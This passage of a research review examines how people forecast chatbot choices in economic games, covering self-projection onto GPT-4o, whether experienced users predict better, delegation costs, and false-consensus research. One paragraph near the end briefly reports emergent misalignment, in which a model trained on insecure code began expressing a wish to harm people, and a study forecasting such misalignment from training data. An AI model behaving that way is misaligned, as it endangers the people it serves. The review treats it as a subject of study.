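Participants may have made their forecasts by repeating the numbers they had typed in the first half. The 200-token dictator game tested this, because none of them had played it. People who had given ten tokens more in the 100-token game forecast about 8.5 tokens more in the 200-token game. Gifts in the four earlier dictator games each accounted for 10 to 18 percent of the variation in these forecasts, while stakes in the wagers accounted for less than 4 percent. Generous people seem to have expected the model to be generous, not just to choose larger numbers in general.

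This is good evidence against plain copying. A participant could still have remembered giving a third and typed a third of 200, which would produce the same pattern without any belief about the model's character. But a participant who did this for lack of anything better to go on was arguably still using themselves as a guide to the model, whatever they would say about its character. Participants who used AI more often did not clearly rely on themselves less.

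### Is it any easier to predict people?

In September 2025, He and colleagues repeated the experiment with 300 new participants, who forecast the average choices of other people instead of the chatbot's. For each task, the researchers divided the ρ for the chatbot by the ρ for people. The ratio ranged from 0.63 to 1.24 and averaged 0.87, so on average people projected their own choices slightly less onto the chatbot than onto other people.

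Participants' average forecasts of other people's choices were much better. They expected others to give 24 tokens out of 100, and the actual figure was 20. In the prisoner's dilemma, they predicted 56 percent cooperation, and the actual rate was 55 percent. Using oneself as a guide does little harm to the average forecast when the target is a crowd of similar people, because the errors of bold and timid forecasters mostly cancel out. Forecasts for GPT-4o were centered on the wrong value, so averaging did not correct them.

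The comparison also suggests that participants knew less about GPT-4o than it appeared. In the 100-token dictator game, they expected the model to give 4.4 tokens more than people actually gave, which produced its score of 0.20. In the later experiment, participants expected other people to give 3.8 tokens more than they actually did. People seem to slightly overestimate anyone's generosity, which happened to move their predictions for GPT-4o in the right direction. Participants may have known a little more about the model in the prisoner's dilemma, where they expected it to cooperate six points less often than people did, while the later group expected other people to cooperate one point more often than they did.

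The two groups took part eight months apart, and the second was older (average age 44, compared with 37), so the researchers advise against drawing strong conclusions from the differences between them. Still, the change in sample is unlikely to explain why forecasts in the guessing game missed by 24 for the model and by less than one for people.

### The same forecasts, other models

Because participants didn't know which chatbot they were predicting, He and colleagues also compared the forecasts with the choices of three other models: GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Of the 27 new scores, 22 were below 0.5.

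The highest score was 0.94, for GPT-4o mini in the 100-token dictator game, where it gave 31.4 tokens and people had predicted 31.7. The same forecasts had scored 0.20 against GPT-4o, so the difference doesn't reflect any learning. Users look well informed about a model when it happens to choose much as people do.

One of the five scores above 0.5, the one for the halved dictator game, is meaningless. GPT-4o mini gave 27.93 tokens and people gave 27.89, so any forecast close to one was also close to the other. The researchers had pre-registered a rule to drop any task with a gap that small, but no task met that condition with GPT-4o.

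A bad forecast isn't always the forecaster's fault, because almost no one could have predicted some of these models' choices. Gemini 1.5 Flash gave away none of 100 tokens, 26 of 300 and half of 200. Gemini 1.5 Pro staked everything on the worse wager and 60 percent on the better one. It also gave away all 100 of its tokens in the game where half of every gift was lost. Knowing how people behave would not have helped a participant predict these choices. These models are old now, and most of them, like GPT-4o, probably had little room to reason.

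### Expecting a machine to be more than human

People sometimes expect a model to choose differently than a person would. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) had 72 students play the two-thirds guessing game for a £3 prize, first against two other students and later against ChatGPT and Claude. The students got no feedback until the end, so their choices depended on what they expected of their opponents.

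The average choice was 29 against people and 23 against the models. The share of students who chose zero, the right answer if every player reasons fully, was 4.2 percent against people and 15.3 percent against the models. Eleven students chose zero against the models. When asked why, six said a model could reason its way to zero, and four expected it to cooperate, since three players who all choose zero share the prize. That expectation is odd because cooperation creates no extra money in this game, and any other shared number would split the prize just as well.

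Both models in fact chose 50. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, explained that the middle of the range was a reasonable guess, and Claude 2 gave a similar explanation.

The students' mistake lost them no money. If two opponents choose 50, any lower number wins. If a student chose 0, for example, the target would be 22, which is closer to 0 than to 50. So a player could be quite wrong about these models and still win the three pounds, and would discover the error only by looking at the numbers the models chose.

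The difference between 29 and 23 is fairly uncertain. Every student played against people first, and practice alone could have lowered later choices. In three of the four sessions, students had already played several rounds before this game, and in those sessions the difference was only about four and was not statistically reliable. The rise in zeros, from 5.6 to 16.7 percent, was somewhat more robust, but with so few students it is still weak evidence.

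The two studies found errors in opposite directions. He and colleagues' American participants predicted that GPT-4o would guess 49, about what people guessed, but it guessed 24. Barak and Costa-Gomes's students played as if the models would guess lower than people, but the models guessed 50. The students came mainly from quantitative subjects and may have thought more about what a computer ought to work out. They also revealed their expectations through their play, whereas the American participants stated a number. A tendency to see models as human can't explain both sets of errors.

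People do seem to expect similar levels of cooperation from AIs and humans. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) cites earlier experiments by Karpus and colleagues in which people expected an AI partner to cooperate as much as a person would. They nevertheless cooperated less with the AI and felt less guilty about exploiting it. Inferring expectations from behaviour, as the guessing game requires, can therefore mislead, because a person may treat a machine differently from a human while expecting the same of both.

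### What a model ought to do for its user

Users who can't predict what a model will do may have firmer views about what it should do. Niszczota and Antoniou asked people in Britain to rate ways of splitting ten pounds, and asked 1,505 Americans about refusing offers in the ultimatum game. In both experiments, participants earned a bonus for picking the most common answer, so the ratings reflect what people think others approve of.

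In Britain, an equal split remained the norm for models, but eight of the eleven possible splits got lower ratings when a model made them than when a person did. The difference was largest for an offer of four pounds (0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1) and disappeared for offers of eight pounds or more. A model that keeps slightly too much for its user seems to annoy people more than a person who does the same.

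The Americans, by contrast, rated a model's refusal of an offer on someone's behalf as no less appropriate than a person's. When the model made the offer, they thought it more acceptable to refuse six pounds or more from it than from a person, but no more acceptable to refuse a low offer. The researchers had instead expected people to be readiest to reject a model's unfair offers.

In the plain dictator games, participants would have predicted GPT-4o's choices better by asking what a well-behaved assistant should do than by asking what people do. The model gave 49 tokens out of 100, 96 out of 200 and 143 out of 300. Anyone who guessed half each time, because half is what one ought to give, would have earned the bonus in all three games. Participants guessed amounts closer to what people actually give, and were wrong by a third or more on average. Asking what an assistant should do would not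 have helped them predict a wager, where there is no norm to follow.

### Handing over the wrong decisions

He and colleagues use a theoretical model to estimate how much such errors would harm a user who can delegate. Suppose a user is deciding how much to give to a charity. An average person would give 50 dollars to a typical charity, and more or less to others depending on how good they are, with a standard deviation of 10 dollars. This user prefers to give 15 dollars more than the average person would, whatever the charity. The loss from a wrong gift is the square of the error in tens of dollars, so an error of 10 dollars gives a loss of 1 and an error of 20 dollars gives a loss of 4.

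The user has three options. The first is to give 65 dollars without looking into the charity. That amount is right on average, but the error for any one charity depends on its unknown quality, and the expected loss is 1. The second is to study the charity and give exactly the right amount, which takes time and effort equivalent to a loss of c. The third is to delegate to an assistant, which is assumed to know how good each charity is and to give what the average person would. The assistant then gives 15 dollars less than this user wants every time, for a loss of 1.5², or 2.25.

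An accurate user would never delegate here. But a user who projects expects the assistant to share some of their own taste. If θ (theta) is how far the user's taste lies from the average, and ρ is the strength of self-projection, then

expected cost of delegating = (1 − ρ)²θ²

true cost of delegating = θ²

If ρ is 0.4, about the middle of the experiment's estimates, the user expects the assistant to fall 9 dollars short, for a loss of 0.81. Delegating therefore looks better to the user than giving 65 dollars without studying the charity. If the effort of studying it would be equivalent to a loss of more than 0.81, the user delegates and loses 2.25 instead of the expected 0.81.

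A user with even more unusual tastes does better. Someone who wants to give 17 dollars above the average expects the assistant to give 10.20 dollars too little, a loss of 1.04. That is slightly worse than giving blind, so this person never delegates and loses at most 1. If users had accurate beliefs, those further from the average would never gain more from having an assistant than those closer to it. With self-projection, the people most at risk are those whose tastes are unusual enough that the assistant serves them badly, but not so unusual that they notice and decline to delegate.

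Anthropomorphic projection can make users worse off when the assistant improves, because they overreact to the improvement. Suppose all users have the same tastes and the assistant gives every charity 21 dollars too much, but users foresee only half of this excess. They expect an error of 10.50 dollars, at a cost of 1.10, and decide for themselves. The developer then reduces the excess to 19 dollars. Users now expect a cost of 0.90 and start to delegate whenever studying the charity would cost more than 0.90, but the true cost of delegating is 3.61.

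These results describe hypothetical users. The experiment measured people's prediction errors but gave them no chance to delegate, so the consequences of those errors come from the theory. The theory also assumes that users always place the assistant's choice between the average human choice and its real one. In the first wager, they placed it beyond the human average, farther from the real choice. The fitted line implies that a cautious person who would stake 12 tokens, as GPT-4o did, would expect the model to stake about 29. That person might well keep a decision they could safely have delegated, which is the opposite of the theory's mistake of delegating decisions users should keep.

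Treating the assistant as the same for everybody is a further simplification. A user can tell it to be generous, and one who did so with the charity might recover most of the 15 dollars. But a user who already expects generosity has less reason to ask for it.

### What depends on GPT-4o

OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February but leave API access unchanged for the time being. Most people therefore no longer use the model whose choices the participants tried to predict, and findings about GPT-4o may not hold for its successors.

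The clearest case is cooperation. Anwar and Georgalos had 234 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against GPT-5.2. The model opened with cooperation in at least 90 percent of games and rarely defected first, even when the players couldn't talk to each other beforehand. GPT-4o cooperated 10 percent of the time, though the two figures aren't directly comparable because it played a single round, in which cooperation can't earn anything later. Even so, someone who still expected a chatbot to open with cooperation 51 percent of the time would now guess too low for GPT-5.2 by about as much as they had guessed too high for GPT-4o.

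Forecasts of the wagers could also become too low, depending on how a newer model weighs risk. If it chose only by average return, it would stake everything in both, and a forecast of 36 tokens, once far too high, would be far too low.

The gap in generosity looks more durable. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the models tested tended to choose equal splits in dictator-style games and showed more aversion to inequality than people usually do in experiments. But changes to the prompt, such as hiding the social setting, shifted the models towards keeping more for themselves. A user who had correctly learned that a model shares equally could therefore mispredict its choice when the same decision appeared as a line in a budget.

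He and colleagues don't expect anthropomorphic projection to stay the same size. They say newer models may well come closer to what people on average believe about them, and they present their figures as evidence about the leading models of early 2025 on a particular set of tasks.

They think self-projection is more likely to last because it doesn't depend on what the model does. A bold user and a timid one would expect different answers from the same model, however good it was. Their evidence is a single experiment in which people had never seen the chatbot's choices, and they leave open whether self-projection would persist.

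Personalisation could weaken the argument. An assistant that remembers a user's earlier decisions may give bolder answers to bolder people, so a user who expects this would be partly right. He et al. allow for this by defining θ as only the part of a person's taste that the assistant hasn't picked up. A gambler whose assistant knows about the gambling would then have less room for error, but could still overestimate how far the assistant has adapted.

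## Do experienced users predict a model's choices better than novices?

The most direct evidence comes from the prediction experiment with GPT-4o. After the 300 participants made their forecasts, He and colleagues briefly surveyed them about their use of generative AI, then checked whether the more experienced users had predicted the model's choices better. They preregistered this comparison, but without a hypothesis about the result.

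They measured experience in four ways. Heavy users, a little under half of the participants, used AI tools on at least two days in a typical week. Paid users had a subscription. The other two measures were whether a participant had ever used the model in question and whether they had used any chatbot that mainly writes text, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or DeepSeek.

### Experience and accuracy

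The researchers put every task on a scale from 0 to 100 and scored each participant by the average distance between their forecasts and the model's choices. For example, someone who expected GPT-4o to stake 36 out of 100 when it staked 12 was off by 24 points on that task. In the statistical comparison, a typical light user was off by about 34 points, and heavy users did better by a negligible 0.13 points.

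That figure has a standard error of 1.33, a measure of how far chance could have moved it. The true difference probably lies within about two standard errors of the estimate, so heavy users might be anywhere from 2.7 points better than light users to 2.5 points worse. The table gives a range calculated the same way for each measure. A negative number means more experienced users had a smaller error or less self-projection.

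| Experience | Change in error (points) | Likely range | Change in self-projection | Likely range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses AI two or more days a week | −0.13 | −2.7 to 2.5 | −0.056 | −0.16 to 0.05 |
| Pays for a subscription | 2.90 | −1.7 to 7.5 | −0.001 | −0.14 to 0.14 |
| Has used OpenAI's GPT models | −1.42 | −5.0 to 2.2 | – | – |
| Has used any text chatbot | – | – | 0.082 | 0.00 to 0.16 |

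Heavy and light users both did much worse than they would have by always guessing the middle of the allowed range. That would have given an error of about 19 points rather than 34, partly because GPT-4o happened to give away roughly half in the plain dictator games.

The test was sensitive enough to detect an advantage in a much smaller group. The 33 participants who copied text from the page, some of whom may have asked a chatbot for the answer, had errors 5.6 points lower than the rest. If regular use had taught people nearly as much as they could learn by asking a chatbot, the comparison should have detected it.

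The results were similar for the other three target models in He and colleagues' study. No measure of experience was associated with a clear gain in accuracy for any of them. The estimate closest to a reliable effect was for paying subscribers, who did 4.6 points worse at predicting Gemini 1.5 Pro.

### Do heavy users rely on themselves less?

Experience could also change how people make their forecasts without making them more accurate. To test this, the researchers extended their earlier equation for self-projection:

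forecast = α + ρ × d + δ × G + γ × G × d + error

Here d is a person's own choice minus the average human choice, and G is 1 for a heavy user and 0 for a light user. ρ is the light users' self-projection, δ shows whether heavy users' forecasts are generally higher or lower than light users', and γ is how much more heavy users project than light users. Self-projection was typically about 0.4, so γ would be about −0.4 if heavy users had stopped using their own choices as a guide altogether.

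Across all nine tasks, the estimated difference in self-projection between heavy and light users was −0.056, with a standard error of 0.052. If two light users gave amounts ten tokens apart, their forecasts for the model would differ by about 4 tokens, compared with about 3.4 for two heavy users whose amounts were also ten tokens apart. Forecasts that took longer than the median time also showed less self-projection, by 0.055, so regular use was associated with about as big a difference as thinking a little longer.

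People who had used a text chatbot projected 0.082 more than people who never had. He and colleagues report this difference as statistically significant, but that is doubtful. Their results imply that only about one participant in ten, or some thirty people, had never used such a chatbot. The calculation also treats the nine tasks as the independent units. With so few units, an estimate should be at least about 2.3 standard errors from zero to count as significant, and this one is 2.05. One person's nine forecasts are also likely to be similar, which the method doesn't account for.

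The results differ by task. In the first wager, self-projection was 0.24 among light users and 0.51 among heavy users, but in the guessing game it was 0.52 among light users and 0.29 among heavy users. Heavy users projected more in both wagers and less in all four dictator games, so using AI may teach people something about its generosity and nothing about its attitude to risk. I consider this weak evidence, since the same people played all four dictator games and most of the differences could be chance. Even if heavy users did rely less on their own generosity, it didn't help them much. Their average forecasts in those games differed from light users' by at most a few tokens and were still far below what GPT-4o gave.

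### How much weight the null result can bear

The accuracy finding is fairly firm within its limits. If using AI twice a week taught people to predict its choices well, heavy users' errors should have been ten or twenty points lower, but the data exclude a reduction of more than about three points. The self-projection finding is much less certain. The likely range includes a drop from 0.40 to 0.24 with heavy use, a reduction of two-fifths.

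The survey's measure of experience is also very coarse. A programmer who works with AI agents all week and someone who drafts emails twice a week both count as heavy users, and neither may ever have watched a chatbot divide money with a stranger. The survey recorded exposure, but not how often people found out that an expectation was wrong.

The sample included few experts. On average, participants used AI two days a week, and only about one in ten seems to have paid for it. If learning a model's tendencies takes thousands of hours of using it, an online sample of 300 Americans would include hardly anyone with that much experience.

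People also choose how much to use AI, which could bias the comparison either way. Those who find chatbots easy to understand may use them more, which would make experience look more useful than it is. But people may also use a chatbot more because they assume it thinks like them, and that assumption could make their predictions worse and hide a real benefit of experience. Only studies that assign experience at random avoid this problem.

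The survey was also run only once, in January 2025, so it can't show whether people's forecasts improved as they gained experience with AI. The test may also have been a poor match for what users knew. Participants weren't told which chatbot they were predicting, so someone who knew Claude well couldn't use that knowledge. GPT-4o had to reply with only a number, whereas users mostly know chatbots that give long explanations.

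One attitude did go with better forecasts. Participants who agreed that AI's decisions are on average similar to people's had errors about 8 percent lower than those who didn't, even though the experiment's main finding was that people overestimate that similarity. This may be because they expected GPT-4o to be more generous, whatever they meant by "similar". In the 300-token dictator game, they expected it to give about 104 tokens and the others expected about 83, while it gave 143. Agreeing with a general statement about AI therefore seems to be a poor guide to whether someone will mispredict it.

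### Noticing when a model has failed

Other comparisons of experts and novices measure different skills. In *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) studied about 21,000 ChatGPT conversations from between 2023 and 2025. They used a language model to rate how skilfully the user behaved in each conversation, and other models to check for signs that it had failed. They counted a failure as visible if the user reacted to it, for example by correcting the answer, and as invisible if the conversation seemed to end well but missed what the user needed, as when someone accepts a confidently stated falsehood and leaves.

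Failures appeared in 64 percent of the most fluent users' conversations and 24 percent of the least fluent users'. But only 22 percent of the most fluent users' failures were invisible, compared with 86 percent of the least fluent users'. Multiplying these figures gives a smaller gap, with invisible failures in about 14 percent of the most fluent users' conversations and about 21 percent of the least fluent users'. The most fluent users also attempted harder tasks, with an average complexity of 3.1 on a five-point scale compared with 1.5, so their record is better than the raw difference suggests.

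However, the comparison is partly circular. Users scored higher on fluency for refining their requests and lower for passively accepting answers, so accepting a wrong answer without comment both lowers a user's score and produces an invisible failure. The score also doesn't measure experience, since a newcomer who argues with the chatbot on the first day would outscore a daily user who never questions it.

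Potts and Sudhof also write that experts quickly learn that chatbots are not the human-like conversation partners they appear to be. That would matter a great deal for projection, but their data don't test it. The data do suggest that some users get much more feedback than others because they push back and see how the model responds. This feedback is about whether the model did what they asked, so a user who asks for a sensible investment and gets a cautious one has nothing to correct unless they wanted something bolder.

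### Judging one's own work with AI

Knowing about AI doesn't necessarily make people better at judging how well they do with it. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 Americans attempted twenty logic problems from a law school admission test and could use ChatGPT as they worked. On average, they solved 13 and believed they had solved 16.5.

The participants also filled in a questionnaire rating their own AI literacy. Those who claimed more technical understanding overestimated their scores more, with a correlation of 0.21. In a second study, of 245 people who expected a bonus for judging themselves accurately, the correlation was 0.20. Correlations of this size account for about 4 percent of the differences between people in overestimation. Ratings on the part of the questionnaire closest to hands-on experience, which covered using AI in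 practice, had no reliable link to overestimation in either study.

In Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, says that AI literacy may be too technical and is "not really helping people actually interact fruitfully with AI systems". His claim goes further than the evidence, because people who overrate their scores may also overrate their technical knowledge. The correlation would then reflect general confidence and have little to do with knowledge of AI. The researchers acknowledge this weakness, which is common in the field. Of the AI-literacy scales that *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) reviews, thirteen rely on people's ratings of their own abilities and only three test those abilities.

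A less noticed result in the same study is closer to a measure of beliefs about the model. Before and after the session, participants estimated how many of the twenty problems ChatGPT would solve alone. The average estimate rose from 16.5 to 17.7, while the true figure was 13.65. Some participants must have entered impossible numbers, because the answers vary more than estimates out of twenty could. But estimates also rose in the two groups whose answers look valid both times, from 16.5 to 17.7 in one and from 16.3 to 18.0 in the other.

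After about forty minutes of working with ChatGPT, people's beliefs about it had become less accurate. They saw twenty fluent explanations but were never told which answers were right, and a wrong explanation can look much like a right one to someone who can't solve the problem. These beliefs were about ChatGPT's capability, so an answer key could have corrected them.

### Relying on a machine's advice

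The effect of experience may not be linear. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, proposed that people who know nothing about AI distrust it, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot rely on it about as much as they should. They tested this on 9,000 adults in nine countries, who had to identify aircraft and could take advice from an algorithm or a human analyst.

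The results broadly followed that curve. People with the least background in AI were slightly more inclined to reject the algorithm's advice. Overreliance appeared among those with a little more background and levelled off among those with the most. "Background" combines knowledge, familiarity and experience, so we can't tell from the curve which of them matters. The survey dates from 2023 or earlier, when few people had used a chatbot for long.

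He and colleagues' comparisons could miss a curve of this shape because they split people into two groups. If a little experience made forecasts worse and a lot made them better, comparing light users with heavy users could average the two effects away. In their estimates, self-projection was higher among people who had tried a chatbot than among those who hadn't, and slightly lower among heavy users than among light ones, which is consistent with such a curve. Neither estimate is reliable enough to establish one, but a larger study should look for it.

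Training may also help some people rely on machines more sensibly. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) gave the same aircraft task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets were less prone to misplaced trust or distrust in the algorithm.

All cadets learn to work with AI as part of their education, and Kahn and colleagues think this probably helped, though they say they can't prove it. The cadets had also learned military decision-making and expected to use such systems in combat. They took the test in May 2025, at least about two years after the public did, and chatbots had become familiar to almost everyone in between. Any of these differences could explain the result.

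In both studies, users had to decide when to accept an answer that was either right or wrong, so the results concern their beliefs about what the model can do.

### Recognising a model's writing

The strongest evidence that people learn from exposure to a model concerns its style. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, asked people to identify which of sixty articles were written by GPT-4o and which by human journalists. Half were by each. Four people who didn't use language models for writing correctly identified 57 percent of the AI articles but mislabeled about half of the human ones as AI, so they were close to guessing. Five people who often used the models for writing identified 93 percent of the AI articles and mislabeled only 3 or 4 percent of the human ones.

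The experts also did well in further tests. They judged 300 articles in all, including some by other models and some that the researchers had altered to escape detection, and their majority vote was wrong about only one. They received no feedback on their answers, so they must have already had the skill. The novices were nearly as confident as the experts (4.0 out of 5, against 4.4), which suggests that people can't easily tell whether they have learned the skill.

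Nine people are a small basis for conclusions about users in general. The researchers found one outstanding reader in their first group of five, then recruited four more with similar backgrounds. All four did well, which is impressive because the researchers had in effect predicted it. But these readers wrote or edited for work, and their skill with prose may matter as much as their time with ChatGPT.

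Some of the knowledge was also specific to certain models. One expert, who relied heavily on words that ChatGPT overuses, identified 80 percent of Claude's articles but also mistook 30 percent of the human-written ones for AI writing. Another did very well until the tests reached OpenAI's newer o1-Pro, then identified only 17 percent of its articles, mistaking signs of informality for proof of a human author. But three experts who had never used Claude still identified nearly all of its articles.

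A likely reason people learn a model's style but not its decision tendencies is that they see more evidence of its style. Someone who edits ChatGPT's drafts every day reads thousands of words they know it wrote, and also reads enough human prose to notice the differences. The novices, who lacked that comparison, mistakenly treated fancy words and a neutral tone as signs of machine writing and expected humans to make fewer grammatical errors than the model.

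A user who asks for investment advice sees perhaps one decision in a conversation, and seldom sees what many other people would have done in the same position. An editor sees many word choices in every draft. Also, the experts could tell that a finished article came from a model, but nobody asked them to predict what the model would write. Still, their success counts against the idea that people always interpret machines as if they were human, at least where the differences are frequent and easy to see.

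### Can specialists foresee what a model will do?

People who build and study models might be expected to predict a model's choices better than ordinary users. A hard test would be emergent misalignment, the result described earlier in which a model trained to write insecure code also began to express a wish to harm people. Even if specialists can explain this result now, that doesn't show they could have foreseen it.

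A fair test needs forecasts written down beforehand, preferably as probabilities. Researchers can then grade them with the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, averaged over many cases. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event an 80 percent chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while always answering 50 percent scores 0.25.

*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) applies this kind of scoring to an automated system that predicts misalignment from training data. For each of 426 combinations of a model, a dataset and a type of bad behaviour, the system predicts whether training the model on the data brings out the behaviour. The researchers put each question to the trained model twenty times, and checked that asking more or fewer times rarely changed how often they found the behaviour. Having specialists forecast the same cases would show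 how they compare with the system and with a simple guess.

Even a specialist who did well on such cases would be reasoning from knowledge of the model's training data. Someone deciding whether to let an assistant handle their savings sees only its answers, and usually can't find out what the developer trained it on.

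## What do studies of learning about other people lead us to expect?

Users have the same difficulty predicting a chatbot's choices as people have predicting each other's. They see what others do but seldom learn why, and they know their own tastes far better than anyone else's. Psychologists and economists have studied for decades how people predict each other's choices and whether evidence improves those predictions.

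The best-known result comes from an experiment in which Ross, Greene and House (1977), in *The "False Consensus Effect"*, asked Stanford students to walk around campus wearing a sandwich board that read "Repent". Students who agreed estimated that 63.5 percent of their peers would also agree, while those who refused estimated that 23.3 percent would, according to Engelmann and Strobel (2004), in *The False Consensus Effect*. People think their own choice is more common than people who chose differently think it is, a pattern that Ross, Greene and House named the false consensus effect. At least one group of students must have been wrong, and many psychologists took the pattern as a sign of faulty reasoning.

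### When it makes sense to project

Stephen Hoch in 1987 and Robyn Dawes in 1989 defended the students. *The Truly False Consensus Effect* (Krueger and Clement, 1994) explains that in this defence, a person's own choice counts as a survey with one respondent, which is still better than no survey.

Suppose someone has chosen A over B and knows nothing about how others choose. Before choosing, they thought every possible share of A-choosers, from 0 to 100 percent, equally likely. Statisticians call this a uniform prior. Their own choice of A is more probable if A is popular, so it should shift their belief towards the higher shares. If p is the share of people who choose A, the chance that the next person does so is

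P(next person chooses A | own choice is A) = ∫p² dp / ∫p dp = (1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. Someone who chose B should expect only a third of others to choose A. Two sensible people can therefore disagree by 33 percentage points simply because each knows a different fact. The Stanford students disagreed by 40, which isn't much more.

The same calculation works for larger samples. If k out of n people, counting oneself, have chosen A, the expected share choosing A is (k + 1)/(n + 2). A person who chose A and then learns that one randomly picked stranger chose B should lower their estimate of A's share from two-thirds to a half. The stranger, on learning of the first person's choice, should lower their estimate of B's share by the same amount. Engelmann and Strobel therefore call the consensus effect false only if people give their own choice more weight than a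 random other person's.

Projection can also make people more accurate, as Hoch argued. If 70 percent of people choose A, someone who guesses that a random other person shares their choice will be right 0.7² + 0.3² = 58 percent of the time on average, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. Krueger and Clement found this in their data. Their students' estimates of how many people agreed with various statements had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true figures. The correlation fell to 0.01 once the researchers removed the influence of the students' own answers, so without projection the students would have had almost no idea which statements were popular.

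### One model for everybody

This defence depends on the forecaster belonging to the group. Fehrler, Renerte and Wolff (2020) state more generally that projection is rational when a person's own type is informative about the other's type. Vanberg (2019), in *A short note on the rationality of the false consensus effect*, derives the link between people's choices and their beliefs from the assumption that everyone's traits come from an unknown common distribution. Students predicting other students are drawn from the same population as them, but GPT-4o isn't drawn from the population of its users.

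Suppose again that 70 percent of users choose A, and that all users predict the same model by projecting their own choice onto it. If the model always chooses B, 70 percent of them are wrong, and if it always chooses A, 70 percent are right. A user's own choice is no evidence of which kind of model it is, because the model would have answered the same way if that user had preferred the other option. If the two kinds of model are equally likely, projection does no better than chance.

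A weaker defence survives. Models learn from human writing, so what people choose may say something about what a model chooses, and one's own choice says something about what people choose. Suppose a user thinks there is a probability w that the model answers like a randomly chosen person, and that otherwise it is equally likely to pick either option. Someone who chose A should then put the chance that the model picks A at

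w × 2/3 + (1 − w) × 1/2

With w at one half, this comes to about 58 percent, and someone who chose B should estimate about 42 percent. The gap between the two estimates is w/3, or about 17 points, which is half the gap for a human stranger. It should disappear for users who already know how people choose, because they learn nothing new from their own choice.

By this standard, some of the projection that He and colleagues measured may have been reasonable. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperators expected about 15 points more cooperation from GPT-4o than defectors did, which a w of about 0.45 would justify. But participants on average projected onto the chatbot nearly as strongly as onto other people, which is harder to defend unless they thought their own choices were nearly as informative about the chatbot as about a random person.

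The case for projection also weakens much faster with a model than with a crowd. If a model is consistent, seeing it choose B is strong evidence about its next answer to the same question, while seeing one stranger choose B is only weak evidence about the next stranger. A user who has watched an assistant make the same kind of choice ten times should give almost no weight to what they would have done. The important question for experienced users is therefore whether people actually drop their first guess when they get better evidence.

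### Feedback that didn't help

Krueger and Clement's answer was pessimistic. They had 122 students at Brown University agree or disagree with 40 statements from a personality test, such as "I like poetry", and later estimate what percentage of people would agree with each. One group first read an explanation of the bias and a request to take it into account, another saw the true percentage after every estimate, a third got both, and a control group got neither.

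For each of the 40 statements, students who agreed with it gave higher estimates than those who disagreed. The gap averaged 12.7 points in the control group and 9.1 in the group given both the explanation and the feedback, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A gap could still reflect sensible inference, so the researchers also tested for excess projection by checking whether each student overestimated agreement more for statements they agreed with than for those they rejected. Suppose someone likes three actors and dislikes a fourth, and the true shares of people who like them are 70, 70, 30 and 30 percent. If this person estimates 80, 80, 80 and 20, they project too much, because they overestimate the share for every actor they like and underestimate it for the one they dislike. Estimates of 60, 60, 60 and 40 are also higher for the liked actors, but they don't show excess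 projection. By this measure the students projected too much, and neither the warning nor the feedback reduced it.

The feedback reduced students' average error from about 22 points to about 19, mainly because they learned to avoid extreme estimates. But knowing the true figure for poetry doesn't help a student estimate how many people are afraid of spiders, so a student could learn how spread out the figures were without learning whether to raise or lower the next estimate. Students with typical answers and those with unusual ones also projected equally, even though the feedback could have taught them how typical they were and so how much to rely on their own answers.

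In a second experiment, 97 students judged the statement "Criticism or scolding hurts me terribly" and learned how one randomly chosen student had answered it. Their own answer moved their final estimate of agreement by 21 points and the other student's by fewer than 10, though the two answers should have counted equally. They did understand that the other student would project. Those who heard that the other student had agreed expected that student to estimate 66 percent agreement, and those who heard that the other had disagreed expected an estimate of 48 percent. But they didn't correct their own estimates for the same tendency.

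Even twenty unanimous examples didn't close the gap. Krueger and Clement described the Stanford sandwich-board study to 222 students and asked them to imagine meeting first one participant who had agreed to wear the sign, then three, then twenty. After imagining twenty, students who would have worn the sign themselves estimated 67 percent agreement, and those who would have refused estimated 52 percent. If their own choices are counted as evidence, the formula gives 96 and 91 percent.

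In a comparison task from the same study, students gave too little weight to evidence even when they had no preference to project, which suggests that projection is only part of the problem. Another 97 students imagined drawing chips from an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue. After one blue chip, the best estimate is 67 percent blue, but three-quarters of the students stayed at 50 percent. After twenty blue chips in a row, their average estimate was 84 percent, when it should have been 95. A user who sees an assistant make one cautious choice may likewise learn less from it than they should.

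### Information that did

The economists Engelmann and Strobel (2001) got the opposite result in *The False Consensus Effect Disappears*. They had groups of sixteen people make simple choices, such as whether to take their payment at once or wait a month for 10 percent interest. In half of the rounds, participants saw the choices of four randomly selected members of their group and then estimated the choices of the remaining eleven. They earned money for accurate estimates. In all five sessions, people gave their own choice less weight than they gave the choices they were shown.

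Their follow-up study, later published as *Deconstruction and reconstruction of an anomaly* (2012), tested how easily the bias would return. It placed 128 students in Bonn in groups of four. Each student started with 10 euros and could vote for a lottery. Each yes vote triggered a separate lottery that took 2 euros from everyone in the group and gave 10 euros to one member at random. Students then estimated how many of the twelve people in the other groups had voted yes, and an exact answer earned 15 euros.

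In one version, the screen showed how the other three group members had voted. In another, it showed only the student's own earnings, from which the student could work out the same information. For example, a student who voted yes and finished with 16 euros could infer that the group had held two lotteries, since 10 − 2 × 2 + 10 = 16, and therefore that exactly one other member had voted yes.

When students could see the votes, the false consensus effect disappeared. In seven of the nine groups with mixed votes, yes voters gave lower estimates than no voters. When students had to work the votes out, yes voters gave higher estimates than no voters in all ten mixed groups, by an average of nearly four people out of twelve. These students spent less time on their estimates than those who saw the votes, so they don't seem to have tried the arithmetic and failed. Most apparently never realised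 that they could learn anything about the others from their earnings.

A third version asked students for an estimate about their own group before showing them the votes. These students clearly projected at first but stopped once they saw the votes. Everyone who had guessed too high or too low revised in the right direction, so stating a guess had not made them cling to it.

### Reconciling the two

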